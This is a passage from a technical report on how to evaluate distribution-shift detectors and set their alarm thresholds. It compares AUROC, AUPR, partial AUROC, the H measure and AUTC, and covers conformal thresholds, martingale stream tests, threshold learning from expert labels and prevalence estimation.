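|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| Shifts caught at 1% FPR | 6% | 80% |
| Shifts caught at 5% FPR | 30% | 81% |
| Shifts caught at 20% FPR | 100% | 84% |
| FPR when catching 95% of shifts | 19% | 75% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel mention a rating scale on which an AUROC above 90% is excellent and one between 80% and 90% is good, though they call the scale debatable and imprecise. A is excellent and B is good on this scale, but a team that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of its unshifted cases would catch 6% of shifts with A and 80% with B.

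The curves cross at an FPR of about 16%, with B better below that point and A better above it. A has the larger total area only because of FPRs that hardly anyone would accept. If the calculation stopped anywhere below an FPR of 68%, B would have the larger area. But A is the right choice for a team that must catch every shift and can check a fifth of its normal cases by hand.

Classifiers' curves often cross. Hand points out that researchers often compare slightly different versions of the same classifier, whose curves are so similar that one is unlikely to lie above the other everywhere. He cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues that compared various classifiers on ten datasets. Only one dataset had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

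Many papers also report the FPR at a TPR of 95%, often written FPR95. In this example it is 19% for A and 75% for B, which is even more misleading for the team that can tolerate few false alarms. FPR95 describes a real operating point, but one suited to users who must catch nearly every shift.

The result also depends on which class counts as positive, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers leave this unspecified. If familiar data are positive, a TPR of 95% means the detector accepts 95% of them, and the "false positives" are the shifts it misses. FPR95 is then 70% for A and 19% for B, which reverses the ranking obtained when shifted data are positive.

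### Measuring only part of the curve

Partial AUROC keeps the average but restricts it to the FPRs that a user might accept. Hand mentions such versions by McClish (1989) and by Dodd and Pepe (2003). For FPRs up to a limit $f$, dividing the area by $f$ gives the average TPR in that range:

$$\text{pAUROC}(f) = \frac{1}{f}\int_0^f \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR}).$$

With a limit of 5%, the result is 0.15 for A and 0.72 for B. With a limit of 20%, it is 0.53 for A and 0.80 for B. Both results give a cautious team a reason to avoid A, which the full area did not.

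This is a sensible compromise when a paper's readers roughly agree on how many false alarms are acceptable. It is less neutral than the full area, because somebody has to choose the limit. With a limit of 20%, the partial area also does not show that A catches more shifts than B at a false alarm rate of exactly 20%. Like the full area, it depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show where to put the threshold.

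### AUPR and the shift frequency

AUPR brings in a quantity that AUROC leaves out, the shift frequency $\pi$. Bayes' rule gives the precision at a threshold:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If half of 10,000 inputs are shifted, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so its precision is 94.7%. If only 2% are shifted, it raises 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones, and its precision is 26.9%. If one input in a thousand is shifted, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Its TPR and FPR are the same in all three cases.

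Since AUPR is an average of precision, it changes with the shift frequency too. A benchmark with equal numbers of shifted and unshifted cases can therefore give a far higher AUPR than a team would see in deployment. When the shift frequency falls from 50% to 2%, AUPR falls from 0.85 to 0.10 for detector A from the earlier example, and from 0.92 to 0.51 for detector B.

Papers that treat the familiar data as positive have the reverse problem. In the example with 2% shifted inputs, 99.8% of the inputs that raise no alarm are unshifted, mainly because nearly all inputs are. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report two versions of AUPR, one with familiar data as the positive class and one with shifted data. Readers need to know which version a score refers to.

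AUPR ranks B above A at both frequencies, so it might seem the better guide. Hendrycks and Gimpel repeat a common view that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. McDermott and colleagues dispute this. They express the two areas in the same form, where $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen shifted case:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\text{FPR}(t)\bigr],$$

$$\text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\text{alarm rate}(t)}\right].$$

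The alarm rate is the share of all cases that score above $t$. Dividing by it gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where alarms are few. Suppose an improved detector swapped the scores 0.8 and 0.7 in the first table, so that the shifted batch ranked above the unshifted one. AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 0.83 and AUPR from 0.76 to 0.87. If it swapped 0.5 and 0.4 instead, AUROC would rise by the same amount, but AUPR would rise only to 0.81.

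McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPR should depend on how the model will be used, not on how rare the positive class is. Giving more weight to mistakes among the highest scores is reasonable if false alarms are a serious problem and the team will act only on those scores. For a team that must not miss a shift, mistakes among low scores matter more, however rare shifts are. Such a team would prefer A, even though B has the higher AUPR.

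They also warn that AUPR can favour some groups over others. In one simulation, 5% of cases in one group and 1% in another were positive. They repeatedly shuffled the ranking slightly and kept the version with the best AUPR. This improved the ranking for the first group and worsened it for the second, whereas selecting by AUROC improved it for both. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar rates of positive cases, and agreed better with the theory when the rates differed more. A company that tuned a shift detector by AUPR across many hospitals might therefore improve it mainly for the hospitals where shifts are frequent.

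### The thresholds that AUROC assumes

Hand's main objection to AUROC, beyond the problem of crossing curves, is that its weighting of false alarms and missed shifts depends on the detector being evaluated. Suppose a user does not yet know how serious a false alarm will be relative to a missed shift, but considers several ratios possible. The user could find the best threshold for each ratio and average the resulting losses. Hand proved that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, except that the weight of each ratio depends on the detector's own scores.

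Detectors A and B are an example of this. On a straight piece of an ROC curve, the intermediate thresholds are optimal for only one cost ratio. If half of the cases are shifted, that ratio equals the slope of the piece. The ratio's weight is the share of cases with scores in that piece. The table gives the costs implicit in the two areas.

| Detector | Cost of a false alarm, relative to a missed shift | Weight |
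|---|---|---|
| A | 6 times as much | 17.5% |
| A | 4.7 times as much | 42.5% |
| A | Nothing | 40% |
| B | 80 times as much | 40.5% |
| B | One fifth as much | 59.5% |

A clinic's costs do not depend on which detector it installs, so comparing the two areas means judging the detectors by different standards. Hand likens this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and then comparing the numbers.

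Hand's alternative, the H measure, answers his objection by using the same cost weights for every detector. The default weights are highest where the two errors have equal costs and fall to zero at the extremes. If half of the cases are shifted, H is about 0.70 for A and 0.68 for B, so it also ranks A higher. The default weights don't help the team that needs an FPR of 1%, which would have to put in its own costs.

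Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming optimal thresholds, which they consider too optimistic. A threshold that is best on validation data may not be best later. They consider a user who picks a case at random and takes its score as the threshold. When both classes are equally common, the average balanced accuracy is then

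$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{AUROC}.$$

Under this interpretation, AUROC treats all detectors alike, so it is a coherent measure. But even a perfect detector has an average balanced accuracy of only 0.75, because a random threshold is often too high or too low. The averages for A and B are 0.7025 and 0.6975. No sensible team would choose a threshold at random, and the average is of little use to a team that has chosen its threshold carefully.

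In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) show how much a model's loss depends on how users choose thresholds. They compared a naive Bayes model with an AUROC of 0.79 and a decision tree with an AUROC of 0.67, averaging each model's loss over all relative weights of the two errors.

| How the user sets the threshold | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
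| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At a score equal to the relative cost | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of positive predictions equals the relative cost | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The model with the larger AUROC was better only under the third method. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that expected loss under this method is a linear function of AUROC. They conclude that a model's expected loss is defined only in combination with a method of choosing thresholds.

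Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, accept that AUROC can be coherent in one situation, when a user will flag a fixed proportion of all cases but does not yet know the proportion. Some monitoring teams work roughly like this, because they have enough staff to inspect only a limited number of batches a day. Even then, AUROC averages over all proportions with equal weight, so flagging 90% of cases counts as much as flagging 1%. A team that already knows its capacity does not need this average. If it can inspect 5% of cases and 2% of all cases are shifted, it will find 27% of the shifts with A and 80% with B.

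The two sides disagree about whether AUROC is a fair way to rank classifiers when the threshold is unknown. Whichever side is right, AUROC does not provide a way to choose a threshold.

### Nine simulated detectors

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consider a different weakness, that AUROC and AUPR don't measure how far apart the scores of familiar and shifted data are. They simulated scores for nine imaginary detectors, in three groups of three with AUROCs of 100%, just over 95% and almost 85%. The detectors in each group had nearly the same AUROC but very different score distributions.

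In the first group, all three detectors separated familiar from shifted data perfectly. Detector 1 left a wide gap between the two sets of scores, so many thresholds would have worked. Detector 2 left almost no gap, so a small change in its threshold would have caused errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that most people would rather deploy detector 1, but the two detectors had identical results on all the standard metrics.

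Detector 4, in the second group, had an AUROC above 95% even though its scores for familiar and shifted inputs were close together. A threshold slightly too low would have caused many false alarms, and one slightly too high would have missed many shifts. In the third group, detector 7 had the best AUPR with shifted data as the positive class, even though it spread the scores of familiar inputs evenly over the whole range. Detectors 8 and 9 separated the data more clearly and had a sensible threshold near 0.4.

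To measure this separation, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose plotting the FPR and the FNR against the threshold itself. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) is the average of the areas under these two curves:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\text{AUFPR} + \text{AUFNR}}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(t)\,dt\right].$$

Lower AUTC values are better. A detector that scores every familiar input 0 and every shifted input 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one that cannot separate them has an AUTC of 0.5. Detectors 1 and 6 had the best values of the nine, and detector 4 had the worst, despite its high AUROC. The researchers also tried AUTC on two real detectors trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

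The formula has a simpler form. The area under the FPR curve is the mean score of the familiar data, and the area under the FNR curve is one minus the mean score of the shifted data. Therefore

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \bar{s}_{\text{familiar}} - \bar{s}_{\text{shifted}}\bigr),$$

so AUTC depends only on the difference between two means. This can produce odd rankings. Suppose one detector scores all familiar inputs 0.4 and all shifted inputs 0.6. It makes no errors with a threshold of 0.5, and its AUTC is 0.4. Another scores 80% of familiar inputs 0 and the rest 1, and does the reverse for shifted inputs. Its AUTC is 0.2, which is better, but at every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 it has an FPR and an FNR of 20%.

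Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge three limits of AUTC. It rewards scores near 0 and 1, which conflicts with the aim of making a score equal the probability that an input is shifted. It gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, although one may do more harm than the other, so they recommend reporting the two component areas separately or weighting them. It also changes when someone transforms the scores. In the example above, stretching the scores 0.4 and 0.6 to 0 and 1 would improve the first detector's AUTC from 0.4 to 0 without changing what it can detect.

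AUTC is also an average over all thresholds, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues want researchers to report error rates at a fixed threshold alongside it. Plots of FPR and FNR against the threshold may be more useful than the area itself, because they show how quickly errors increase on either side of a chosen threshold.

### Areas on biased batches

Both areas also depend on which unshifted batches the test included. If researchers draw those batches at random, AUROC and AUPR do not measure false alarms on batches from one patient or one night.

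Suppose the scores of random unshifted batches follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of shifted batches have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. AUROC is then 0.98, and a threshold of 1.645 gives an FPR of 5%. If unshifted batches from a single night have a mean score of 2 and the same standard deviation, this threshold raises an alarm on 64% of them. AUROC for these batches against the shifted ones would be only 0.76, but a benchmark that uses only random unshifted batches does not measure this.

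Including biased batches in the evaluation does not always reveal the problem. If every batch comes from a single night, the bias may raise the scores of shifted batches by 2 as well. The ranking of shifted and unshifted batches then stays the same, so AUROC is again 0.98. A researcher who tested the detector only on single nights would find an excellent AUROC, but a threshold set on random batches would give a false alarm on nearly two in three of the unshifted single-night batches.

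*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, separates these effects. It computes AUROC and AUPR by comparing scores after a fault with fault-free scores from the same time steps, so a score that merely rises as a run goes on does not count as successful detection. Because such a rise could still cause false alarms at a fixed threshold, the reporting template lists score drift on fault-free data and false positives at the operating threshold separately from AUROC and AUPR.

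## Choosing a threshold when the coming shift is unknown

A team that has chosen a detector still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. It could calculate the best threshold if it knew the score distributions of shifted and unshifted data, how frequent shifts are and how harmful each kind of error is. Before deployment, most teams have plenty of unshifted data but no examples of the shift they will meet, so they know only the unshifted distribution.

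### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let $f_0(s)$ and $f_1(s)$ be the probability densities of the score among unshifted and shifted cases. A false alarm costs $c_{\text{FP}}$, a missed shift costs $c_{\text{FN}}$, and $\pi$ is the shift frequency. If $A$ is the set of scores that trigger an alarm, the expected cost per case is

$$c_{\text{FP}}(1-\pi)\int_A f_0(s)\,ds + c_{\text{FN}}\,\pi\left(1-\int_A f_1(s)\,ds\right) = c_{\text{FN}}\,\pi + \int_A \bigl[c_{\text{FP}}(1-\pi)f_0(s) - c_{\text{FN}}\,\pi f_1(s)\bigr]ds.$$

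The first term on the right doesn't depend on $A$. The cost is therefore lowest if $A$ contains exactly the scores for which the square bracket is negative, which means raising an alarm when

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} > k, \qquad k = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}(1-\pi)}{c_{\text{FN}}\,\pi}.$$

The fraction on the left is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a score under a shift divided by its probability without one. If 2% of cases are shifted and a missed shift is ten times as bad as a false alarm, $k$ is $0.98/(10 \times 0.02) = 4.9$. An alarm is then justified only when the score is at least 4.9 times as likely under a shift as without one.

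Suppose unshifted scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a shift moves the mean to $d$. The likelihood ratio is $e^{ds - d^2/2}$, which rises with the score, so the rule reduces to a single threshold:

$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln k}{d}.$$

When both kinds of error are equally serious and shifted cases are as common as unshifted ones, $k$ is 1 and the best threshold is $d/2$. For a shift of $d = 3$, the threshold is 1.5, and the FPR and FNR are both 7%. If the actual shift is $d = 1$, the same threshold misses 69% of shifted cases. The table compares the best thresholds for each shift, first for $k = 1$ and then for the rarer shifts of the previous example.

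| Threshold | FPR | FNR if $d = 3$ | FNR if $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50, best for $d = 3$ when $k = 1$ | 7% | 7% | 69% |
| 0.50, best for $d = 1$ when $k = 1$ | 31% | 1% | 31% |
| 2.03, best for $d = 3$ when $k = 4.9$ | 2% | 17% | 85% |
| 2.09, best for $d = 1$ when $k = 4.9$ | 2% | 18% | 86% |

In the last two rows, the best threshold hardly depends on the size of the shift. A weaker shift lowers the midpoint between the two means, but a score must then lie farther above that midpoint to be strong evidence of a shift, and here the two effects nearly cancel. The team can therefore choose a reasonable threshold without knowing $d$, though it still cannot tell whether the detector will miss a sixth of shifted cases or most of them. If shifts occur 2% of the time and both errors are equally harmful, the best threshold for $d = 1$ rises to 4.4, where the detector almost never raises an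 alarm. A lower threshold would cause more harm through false alarms than it would prevent by detecting more shifts.

The costs depend on the unknown shift too. In their 2025 risk assessment, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assign a cost to each combination of shift, alarm and prediction, and suggest that hospitals take these costs from clinical economics. Their polyp network was wrong about 26% of images from one outside source and 67% from another. If a missed shift does harm only when the network is wrong, the cost of missing it, $c_{\text{FN}}$, is about 2.6 times as high for the second source.

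A single threshold can also be the wrong kind of rule. If shifted scores keep a mean of 0 but have twice the standard deviation, the best rule for $k = 1$ raises an alarm for scores above 1.36 or below −1.36. A team that has never seen shifted data has little reason to add the lower limit.

### One threshold against several real shifts

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each out-of-distribution dataset, which nobody can do once a detector is deployed. They instead applied one threshold per detector to several datasets. They tested ODIN, which adjusts a trained network's inputs and outputs so that its confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and SNGP, which builds the network to be sensitive to an input's distance from the training data. Both are several years old, so the error rates describe an earlier generation of detectors.

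The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One threshold gave an FPR of 5% on familiar images. The other made the FPR equal to the FNR on a practice shift, CIFAR-100, which is a similar set with different classes. The final test used Tiny ImageNet (objects), LSUN (mostly rooms and buildings) and SVHN (house numbers).

| | ODIN, 5% FPR | ODIN, tuned on CIFAR-100 | SNGP, 5% FPR | SNGP, tuned on CIFAR-100 |
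|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 19.6% | 5.0% | 16.2% |
| Missed, Tiny ImageNet | 4.3% | 0.5% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| Missed, LSUN | 11.4% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Missed, SVHN | 50.9% | 17.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

At the same FPR, ODIN missed one image in 23 from Tiny ImageNet and half of the house numbers, although its AUROC on them was 90%. SNGP performed worst on Tiny ImageNet, so a team could not have learned from ODIN's results which shift to worry about with SNGP.

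The shift also determines whether the second threshold is worth its extra false alarms. For ODIN, it raises the false alarm rate by 14.6 percentage points and lowers the FNR by 33.9 points on SVHN but only 3.8 on Tiny ImageNet. If false alarms and misses are equally harmful, and shifted and unshifted inputs are equally common, the second threshold is better for SVHN and the first is better for the other two datasets. With SNGP, the first threshold is slightly better for Tiny ImageNet and clearly better for the other two.

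High miss rates at a fixed FPR are common. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that thresholds with an FPR of 5% missed 60% to 96% of outside inputs on OpenOOD, a benchmark that covers many detectors and datasets. A follow-up, *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025), gives miss rates of 32% to 91% when the familiar data came from CIFAR-10.

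### Putting the threshold on predicted loss

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues (IEEE Access, 2025) analysed several popular detectors and found that the best threshold for one type and severity of shift does not necessarily suit another. They therefore prefer to predict the model's loss. A score of 1.5 has no meaning outside a particular detector, so a team can only judge it against examples of shifts. If the prediction is instead an overlap of 0.6 between the model's outline of a polyp and the true one, doctors can interpret it directly and decide what overlap they need without knowing what will go wrong with the camera.

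This removes $f_1$ from the choice of threshold, but only if the relation between score and loss is the same for new shifts as for the altered images used to train the predictor. The reported relation was often fairly strong. A shift that harmed the model without raising the scores would still get a low predicted loss.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, 2026) applies a similar approach to object detection, describing a method that predicts when a detector will miss something important, such as a person. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of people in the images the method accepted, compared with 64.3% without filtering. The method also did much better than out-of-distribution detectors on six other visual styles. The object detector still missed about one person in six in the accepted images, which would be too many for use in a car.

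### Fixing the false positive rate from unshifted data

A team can leave $f_1$ out of the calculation altogether and choose a threshold for its FPR alone. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, offers a way to do this for any score. The team collects the scores of $n$ unshifted cases that played no part in training, sorts them from lowest to highest, and takes as its threshold the score at rank

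$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the FPR it is willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new unshifted case is exchangeable with the $n$ earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only from the places above $r$, so without ties

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{n+1-r}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

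With 99 scores and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 95th score in ascending order, which is the fifth highest. With 999 scores, it is the 950th. The FPR is exactly 5% in both cases. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't have to be normally distributed, and they can even be p-values from an incorrect formula.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of scores the team might have collected. The one set it did collect may contain unusually few or many high scores. For continuous scores, the FPR of the resulting threshold follows a beta distribution across sets, with parameters $n+1-r$ and $r$. With 99 scores, the FPR has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and 90% of sets give an FPR between 2.0% and 9.0%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation is 0.7 points and the range is 3.9% to 6.2%.

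A team that wants to be 95% sure that its own FPR is at most 5% can use a stricter threshold: the second highest of 99 scores or the 39th highest of 999. The average FPR then falls to 2.0% with 99 scores or 3.9% with 999. With fewer than 19 scores, even the ordinary rule is unusable at the 5% level because the required rank is greater than the number of scores.

For a batch detector, $n$ is the number of batches. If each of a clinic's batches comes from one patient, the clinic needs 99 patients to get the first of these spreads, and 10,000 frames from five patients would not be enough.

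None of this limits the FNR, because the calculation uses no information about shifted data. In the normal example, a threshold with an FPR of 5% misses 9% of shifted cases if $d = 3$, 36% if $d = 2$ and 74% if $d = 1$. As $d$ approaches zero, the FNR approaches 95%. No threshold could prevent this, because when a shift barely changes the scores, shifted data trigger alarms only slightly more often than unshifted data do.

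A limit on the FNR therefore requires an assumption about the smallest shift that matters. If only shifts with $d \geq 3$ do harm, a threshold of 1.36 keeps the FNR at or below 5% for all of them, with an FPR of 9%. Applying the same limit to shifts with $d = 2$ would raise the FPR to 36%. In the experiment by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, CIFAR-100 served as such a worst case because, at the tuned threshold, both detectors missed a larger share of its images than of any final test set. But real shifts don't lie on a single scale, and the next one may be harder to detect than the practice shift.

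### What biased samples do to the guarantee

The conformal argument requires the new score to be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, but with biased data it is not. If the $n$ scores come from random batches and the new batch comes from one night, the new score tends to rank near the top, and the FPR can be many times $\alpha$.

A team can restore the guarantee by using one batch from each of 99 nights, if the new night is exchangeable with those nights. The 5% false alarm rate then applies to the first batch of a randomly chosen night. Later batches from that night share its weather and animals, so the false alarms may all fall on one night in twenty and continue until morning.

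A conformal guarantee is an average over groups, so it can hide a high error rate in one of them. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives an example with polyp images, using conformal risk control, which applies the conformal idea to an average loss instead of an error rate. A single threshold for all polyps kept the overall loss below the permitted 10%. But of three groups divided by polyp size, the two with the largest polyps exceeded that limit, and the loss in the worse of the two was 31.9%.

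Separate thresholds for each group solve this if the team knows the groups and has enough data for each. An FPR of 5% requires at least 19 unshifted scores per group. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) studies warnings about parts of an image. It compares a single threshold with separate ones for the boundary of a predicted outline and for the rest. In one example, only the separate thresholds produced a warning about a confident false detection. In the two worst examples, the risk score barely responded to the network's error, so no threshold could have caught it without marking a large part of the image.

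If the groups are unknown, a team may still be able to limit how biased its data can be. Suppose selection makes no kind of input more than $M$ times as common as in the data used to set the threshold. With the selection weight $w(x)$, the FPR on the biased data is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x) > t\}\bigr] \leq M\,\alpha.$$

$M$ is 5 on the ward where older patients are five times as common as in the whole hospital. A threshold with $\alpha = 1\%$ keeps the FPR for single patients there at or below 5%, but it raises the FNR for a shift of $d = 3$ from 9% to 25%.

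The bound is useless for batches. If a source makes night images 1.8 times as common, a batch of 32 night images is $1.8^{32}$, or about 150 million, times as likely as it would be under random sampling.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies a related idea to monitors that predict whether a system will break its specification. The user sets a limit on the difference between the two distributions, and a larger limit widens the conformal margin. The guarantee holds only if the actual difference stays within that limit, which may be hard to choose when the team cannot foresee the next shift.

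### Thresholds for data streams

The martingale in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* has an alarm threshold of 100, which limits the probability of any false alarm in a whole stream to 1%. A small neural network receives two episodes, such as two taxiing runs by an aircraft, one new and one from a store of old data. It guesses which is new. Without a shift, the two are exchangeable, so the guess is right half of the time however the network has learned. If $S_n$ is the number of right guesses among the first $n$, the running score is

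$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}.$$

Each right guess multiplies the score by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. Without a shift, these multipliers average 1, as the 1% limit requires.

After a shift, the score reaches 100 sooner if the network can easily recognise new episodes. If it is right 90% of the time, an alarm typically follows after about 16 episodes, and if it is right 70% of the time, after about 58. At a constant 60%, the score tends to shrink, because one wrong guess outweighs one right guess. The probability of ever reaching 100 is then below one half, so the user might never get an alarm even though the network has found a real difference. The paper acknowledges that, because some shifts are too small, no test can guarantee a detection time for every shift unless it raises alarms all the time.

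Biased sampling breaks the 1% limit just as it breaks the conformal one. Suppose the stored images from a wildlife camera are half day and half night, and tonight's images are all dark. A network that guesses that the darker image is the new one is right whenever the stored image shows day and half the time when it shows night, so 75% of the time overall. The score then typically reaches 100 after about 35 images, even on an ordinary night.

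In *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2022) chose not to limit false alarms over the whole stream. Their detector also trains a classifier to distinguish old from new data, but it uses only a recent window and raises an alarm if a confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy excludes one half. The FPR stays below the chosen level at each step, but false alarms add up over time. They argue that a limit over all steps would make it impossible to guarantee detecting a shift that begins late.

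After 100 episodes without a shift, for example, the recency martingale's score has typically fallen to about six millionths. Without a restart, it then needs 44 correct guesses in a row to reach 100, compared with 13 at the start.

Jang and colleagues also prove a limit on the FNR, but the proof assumes that the classifier's accuracy exceeds one half by some minimum amount. With 100 old and 100 new inputs in the window and a level of 5%, the detector raises an alarm if the classifier gets at least 115 of the 200 right. By the normal approximation, the detector misses about 21% of shifts if the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, and 74% if it is 55%. A team cannot know the accuracy in advance, so it cannot use the proof to calculate the FNR for the next shift.

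Running two martingales at once can also identify what kind of shift has occurred. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), such a pair correctly distinguished a degraded sensor from a new environment in simulated taxiing and raised no false alarms. After an alarm, a team could switch to a threshold that suits that type of shift, if it has one ready.

### Learning the threshold from checked alarms

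Once shifted inputs start to arrive, experts can label them, and the team can estimate the FNR instead of guessing it. Vishwakarma and colleagues propose a method for systems in which a person examines every flagged input anyway, such as a hospital where radiologists read the scans that a model rejects. Vishwakarma and colleagues treat familiar data as the positive class, so their FPR is the FNR in this report.

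1. The system begins by flagging every input, and an expert decides whether each one really comes from outside the training distribution.
2. Later, the expert checks all flagged inputs and a random fifth of the others. Each outside input found in the random checks counts five times, to represent those that nobody checked.
3. For every possible threshold, the system estimates the FNR and adds a safety margin, which shrinks as the experts confirm more outside inputs.
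4. The highest threshold for which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5% becomes the new threshold.

The margin holds for all thresholds and all times together, so the system can recalculate after every input. At first, the system flags every input for experts to examine. In simulations where 20% of inputs came from outside, experts had to examine an average of 1,770 inputs before the system could stop flagging everything. When only 2.5% came from outside, they had to examine 14,167. Both totals include about 354 outside inputs, which seems to be the number the margin requires. The experiments used a smaller margin than the one in the proof, with constants chosen by simulation, and the full margin would take longer.

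Biased sampling of familiar data does not affect this guarantee. As Vishwakarma and colleagues note, the rate they control depends only on the outside data, so changing the mix of familiar inputs or the shift frequency does not alter the right threshold. A night of dark but familiar images may still cause many false alarms, each taking up an expert's time. In their simulation, where outside scores lay 2.9 standard deviations from familiar ones, an FNR of 5% implies an FPR of about 11% even without bias.

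Bias in the outside data does matter, because the proof assumes that inputs are independent and that outside inputs keep the same distribution. A hundred frames from one foggy night would shrink the margin as much as a hundred independent examples of fog. If a new kind of shift is harder to recognise, the threshold learned from the old kind will miss too much of it until enough new labels arrive. Estimating the FNR from recent outside inputs alone shortens this period, but the margin then stays wider and the threshold more cautious than necessary. In a variant for critical applications, the system goes back to flagging everything as soon as it detects a change.

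Yamada and colleagues use the expert labels to retrain the score as well as to move the threshold. When they started from a common confidence score and the outside data stayed the same, retraining eventually raised the share of familiar images that passed without an alarm to more than 40% above what the threshold alone achieved, at an FNR below 5%. When the outside data changed from photographs of places to CIFAR-100, the retrained score at first missed more outside images than the fixed score did, because it had specialised in places, but it soon recovered and did better again. Their proof covers a more careful variant than the one they tested, and their experiments involve new kinds of content, not fog, noise or a change of camera.

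Both methods label single inputs. A batch detector could use the same procedure with one label per batch, but if it needed a similar number of confirmed cases, a team would have to wait for about 350 shifted batches, which is more than most clinics will ever see.

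## What users can work out from both error rates

Once a team has set its threshold, the detector has one TPR and one FPR. A user can use these two rates to calculate how many alarms to expect, how often shifts occur, how accurate the model is in use and what the detector's errors cost. Neither rate alone is enough for these calculations, and neither is their average.

If a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and 2% of batches are shifted, then in 1,000 batches it will on average catch 18 of the 20 shifted ones and raise a false alarm on 49 of the other 980. Two very different detectors have the same balanced accuracy as this one, 0.925.

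| Per 1,000 batches | TPR 90%, FPR 5% | TPR 100%, FPR 15% | TPR 85%, FPR 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Correct alarms | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Missed shifts | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| False alarms | 49 | 147 | 0 |
| Precision | 27% | 12% | 100% |

The FPR alone would not help much either. A program that raised alarms at random on 5% of all batches would also cause 49 false alarms, but it would catch only one of the 20 shifts.

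With both rates, a user can also work out how likely a shift is when the detector raises no alarm. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for negative medical tests, and the same formula applies here. The first detector raises no alarm on 933 batches, two of which are shifted, so the probability of a shift falls from 2% before the test to 0.2% after it.

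### Estimating the shift frequency

The expected alarm rate is the sum of correct and false alarms. If $\pi$ is the shift frequency,

$$\text{alarm rate} = \text{TPR}\,\pi + \text{FPR}\,(1-\pi) = 0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 6.7\%.$$

A user who took the alarm rate for the shift frequency would overestimate it more than threefold. But the equation also works in reverse. The alarm rate equals $\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\pi$, so

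$$\pi = \frac{\text{alarm rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 2\%.$$

The formula requires no labels from deployment, only a count of alarms and the two error rates from earlier tests. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen, who used it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to correct the share of people who test positive for a disease. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) traces the formula's use back to at least the 1960s. In machine learning it is called "adjusted classify and count".

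*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and given a false positive for one of 32 uninfected women. The corrected estimate of prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which was estimated from those 32 women.

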